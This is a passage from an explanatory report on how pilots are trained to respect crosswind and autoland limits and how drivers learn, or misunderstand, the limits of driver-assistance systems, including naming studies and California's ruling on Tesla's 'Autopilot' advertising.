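| Misapplying it | HondaJet, Orlando | A fixed method for gusts and for choosing a wind report |
| Knowingly exceeding it | Pilot refused another runway | A decision made in advance, and an employer who supports it |

A single case can involve more than one error. The Orlando crew knew the aircraft's limit, replaced it with a more convenient one and then left out the gusts. Distinguishing between the errors is still useful, because punishing pilots does not fix an ambiguous manual, and clarifying it does little for those who feel obliged to land.

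A lower company limit can help with all three errors because it leaves room for a mistake. After an accident involving a Boeing 737-800, Irish investigators argued that lower crosswind limits help crews decide. Van Es contrasts this with Boeing's guidelines, which exceeded the demonstrated values and were based on simulator sessions and engineering judgement, without flight tests. Boeing had produced them for airlines that wanted more alternative airports on long routes.

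### How airlines train crews

Crews need training before they use autoland, even in good weather. Norden describes Airbus's course for low-visibility operations, which consists of computer-based self-study modules and one simulator session. Airlines that do not fly in low visibility should teach a similar course without the items specific to fog.

European airline pilots also have to pass a flying check every six months, usually in a simulator. Regular sessions help only if they include the relevant conditions. The Hamburg crew had not been able to practise landing in such a strong crosswind during basic training or simulator checks. The co-pilot, who was flying, had never landed an A320 in one, and the investigators thought the captain should have made the landing.

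Most of the airlines Van Es surveyed therefore set lower limits for less experienced pilots. He also cites a US rule that bars first officers with under 100 hours on an aircraft type from landing in crosswinds above 15 knots. Some operators add such a limit only after an incident. The operator of a BAe ATP, a twin-engined turboprop, introduced a crosswind limit for new co-pilots and changed its crosswind training after the aircraft ran off the runway at Birmingham in May 2020, the AAIB reports.

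*Recommendation 001/06*, from New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, called for training that prepares ATR 72-500 pilots for crosswinds up to the aircraft's demonstrated value. But simulators tend to make landings on wet or slippery runways too easy, so a pilot who copes with 30 knots in the simulator may become overconfident. An instructor can reduce this risk by raising the gusts until the right response is to go around, so that the pilot also practises abandoning a landing.

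#### Supervising autoland

On a basic runway, Norden asks crews to divide their tasks as they would in fog, be ready to disconnect the autopilot, and have the runway in sight by the normal minimum height for that approach. If something goes wrong, they should take over completely rather than push the rudder pedals to "assist" the autopilot. The captain at Munich pushed the pedals for about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

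Norden also recommends autoland for tired crews, for example after a long night flight. This is reasonable, since a tired pilot may land badly by hand. But the crew must still supervise autoland, and supervision is the task that suffers most from fatigue. A tired pilot is slower to notice that the aircraft is drifting off the centreline. The crew can compensate by deciding beforehand what will make them take over.

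#### Deciding before the approach

Knowing a rule is often not enough to make a crew follow it. Airlines require a go-around when an approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project found that crews went around on only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others ended in an uneventful landing, which gives crews little reason to change.

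A crew that agrees before the descent how to apply a limit has less to judge in the busiest minute of the flight. With a 20-knot limit, the pilots might agree: "We use the tower's wind and count the full gust. If it's above 20 across the runway, we go around and divert, and either of us can call it." This settles which source to use, how to treat gusts, what to do next and who may decide, whereas the Orlando crew had settled only where to divert.

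To keep to the agreement, pilots also need enough fuel and their employer's support. Van Es told Rosenkrans that companies should make it their policy for pilots to ask for another runway, or divert, whenever they are uncomfortable with the wind. The L-410 crew had taken enough fuel for one diversion back to the island and had few choices left once the wind there increased.

### Finding exceedances afterwards

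Crews usually exceed a limit without having an accident. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 landings a year, crews exceed a wind limit on one in 200, and one exceedance in 1,000 damages an aircraft. The airline has 500 exceedances a year but only one damaged aircraft every two years. If it waits for damage before investigating, it learns almost nothing about the other 999 in every 1,000 exceedances.

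Airlines can find many of these cases through flight-data monitoring. After each flight, software compares the recorded speeds, heights, bank angles and control movements with thresholds, and analysts examine the events it flags. A threshold on approach speed would have caught the A340-500's fast approach at JFK. Analysts could also find that many crews approach one runway too fast, which suggests a problem with the approach and not with the pilots.

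Landings that exceeded the crosswind limit are harder to find because the aircraft's own wind calculation becomes unreliable as the pilot lines up with the runway. An analyst can instead look up the landing time in the airport's wind log. The logged wind is the one the crew should have compared with the limit, but it may differ from the wind the aircraft met.

European rules require airlines to run non-punitive flight-data monitoring programmes for aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes. In the United States, such programmes are voluntary. The L-410 weighed at most 6.4 tonnes, far below the European threshold. Investigators read its flight recorder only because witnesses had seen the wingtip almost touch the runway. The data showed speeds of up to 148 knots with the landing gear down, above the limit of 135.

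Monitoring alone does not make crews comply. The airline also has to tell pilots what it found and change the training or the limit. If pilots expect punishment, they may report less about why they continued, and the recorder cannot show their reasons.

### What drivers think their cars can do

Drivers can usually switch on driver assistance without any instruction. Unlike airline pilots, they have no six-monthly check, no second pilot and no colleague who reads the data afterwards. Someone who buys the car second-hand or hires it at an airport may not get even a short demonstration.

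Many owners misunderstand systems much simpler than Level 2 assistance. For *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, surveyed owners of recent cars. About 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limits, or wrongly believed it could reliably detect pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles passing at high speed. Nearly 40% confused a system that only warns of a collision with one that also brakes.

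These are failures of knowledge, so instruction could help. But drivers also break rules they know, as flight crews do when they continue unstable approaches. Instruction may therefore help an owner who thinks blind-spot monitoring detects every bicycle more than one who plays a phone game while driving despite knowing the rules. Driver monitoring and lockouts are better suited to the second case.

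### Manuals, demonstrations and practice

Researchers have tested several ways of teaching drivers, though mostly with small groups.

For *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, in three simulator drives over six weeks. One group first read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred. With experience, all three groups came to understand the system's real behaviour better. But in the group that had not been told about the problems, trust and acceptance fell and did not recover. Drivers who knew about the problems in advance came to trust the system more over time. A manufacturer that hides limits to make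 its system attractive may therefore reduce drivers' trust and acceptance.

Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 drivers who used adaptive cruise control on real roads ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never experienced. This is a serious problem for rare hazards. A driver who reads when buying the car that it may not brake for a stationary lorry may not encounter one for two years, and may have forgotten the warning by then.

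In *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), Forster and colleagues gave each of 24 people an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or a general description of the system. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding and how well they operated the system in a simulator. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one and a half standard deviations, so it cannot show whether a tutorial is somewhat better than a manual. The researchers also had participants read the manual, which owners at home may not do.

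In 2019, IIHS showed 80 people videos of a car's instrument display, after giving half of them a brief introduction to its symbols. The introduction helped people recognise that lane centring was inactive, but many still could not explain why it was inactive. People in both groups struggled to tell when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead.

In *Get ready for automated driving using Virtual Reality*, Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda (2018) compared 60 people who trained with a manual, a simulator or a virtual-reality headset. Those who had practised in the simulator or headset responded faster to takeover requests than those who had read the manual. The test followed soon after the training, so it does not show whether the advantage would last until a real request weeks later.

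A complete list of limits may not be the best thing to teach. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared training on the limitations of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) with training on the driver's responsibility, and stated their conclusion in the title, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*. This makes sense for Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road whether or not a hazard is on the list. It would suit Level 3 less well, since that driver is allowed to look away and mainly needs to recognise and answer a takeover request.

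The longest of these studies lasted two months, while people keep cars for years. Over those years, a software update can change the limits or the alerts. Pilots receive revised manuals and have to learn the changes, but a driver may install an update overnight without reading the notes.

### Product names and advertising

People who never open the manual still see a system's name. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". For the four other names in the survey, including "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist", the share was 33% or less. The survey gave people only the names, but some had probably read about Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may account for part of the difference.

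An AAA Foundation experiment in 2020 avoided this problem by inventing the names. Ninety people learned about the same driver-assistance system and tried it on the road. Researchers told one group it was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. They told the other group it was called "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits. In the first group, 42% thought the name made it sound as though the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the second. If the groups were equal in size, and allowing only for chance, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 48 percentage points. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects on what people believed about the system.

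#### California's case against Tesla

From May 2021 Tesla advertised its assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge found the two terms misleading, and the California DMV adopted that finding in December 2025 (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

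Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026). In February 2026 the department decided that the company had done enough and dropped the suspension. Tesla still went to court to overturn the finding, arguing that it unfairly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

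Customers have had less success so far. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian owners to sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that every member of the group had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false.

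The Californian case took more than four and a half years to change the advertising. Owners who bought their cars during that time had already formed their beliefs about the system, and changing its name on a website does not correct those beliefs.

#### Reserved words in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. A company that used a reserved term to market any other vehicle to drivers would commit an offence. A second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without supervision. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve and planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

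Restrictions on listed words are quick to enforce because nobody has to prove what customers believed. But a company can avoid the listed words and still give the wrong impression, such as by showing a video of a driver whose hands are off the wheel. The second offence is meant for such cases and will probably require the kind of argument that took years in California.

### A syllabus for pilots and drivers

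In the table below, "tested" means that researchers measured whether the teaching changed what people knew or did. None of the driver trials measured crashes, and the advice for pilots comes from investigations, surveys and expert judgement.

| What to teach or provide | For whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One crosswind limit, labelled as binding, with a rule for gusts | Pilots | Expert advice, based on a survey and several incidents |
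| Use of the latest tower report, counting the full gust | Pilots | Expert advice |
| Simulator practice in gusty crosswinds, including going around | Pilots | Expert advice |
| A trigger for going around or diverting, agreed before the approach | Pilots | Expert advice |
| Complete takeover from the autopilot when an autoland goes wrong | Pilots | Expert advice, based on incidents |
| The driver's responsibility, before any list of limits | Level 2 drivers | Tested in a simulator |
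| The main limits, before the first drive | Drivers | Tested in small trials |
| Practice in answering a takeover request | Level 3 drivers | Tested over a short period |
| Reminders of limits the driver has not met | Drivers | Forgetting observed in 15 drivers, reminders untested |
| A new lesson when an update changes the limits | Drivers | Untested |
| A name that does not suggest self-driving | Buyers of Level 2 cars | Partly tested, for beliefs and not for driving |

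Manufacturers could test the reminders, because many new cars can display messages and send back data on how people use them. A manufacturer could show a two-minute reminder about low sun to a random half of its owners, then compare how often each half uses the assistance in low sun over the next six months. If 20% of owners use it in low sun without the reminder and 18% do with it, the trial would need about 6,000 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large manufacturer could recruit that many from the owners of a single model.
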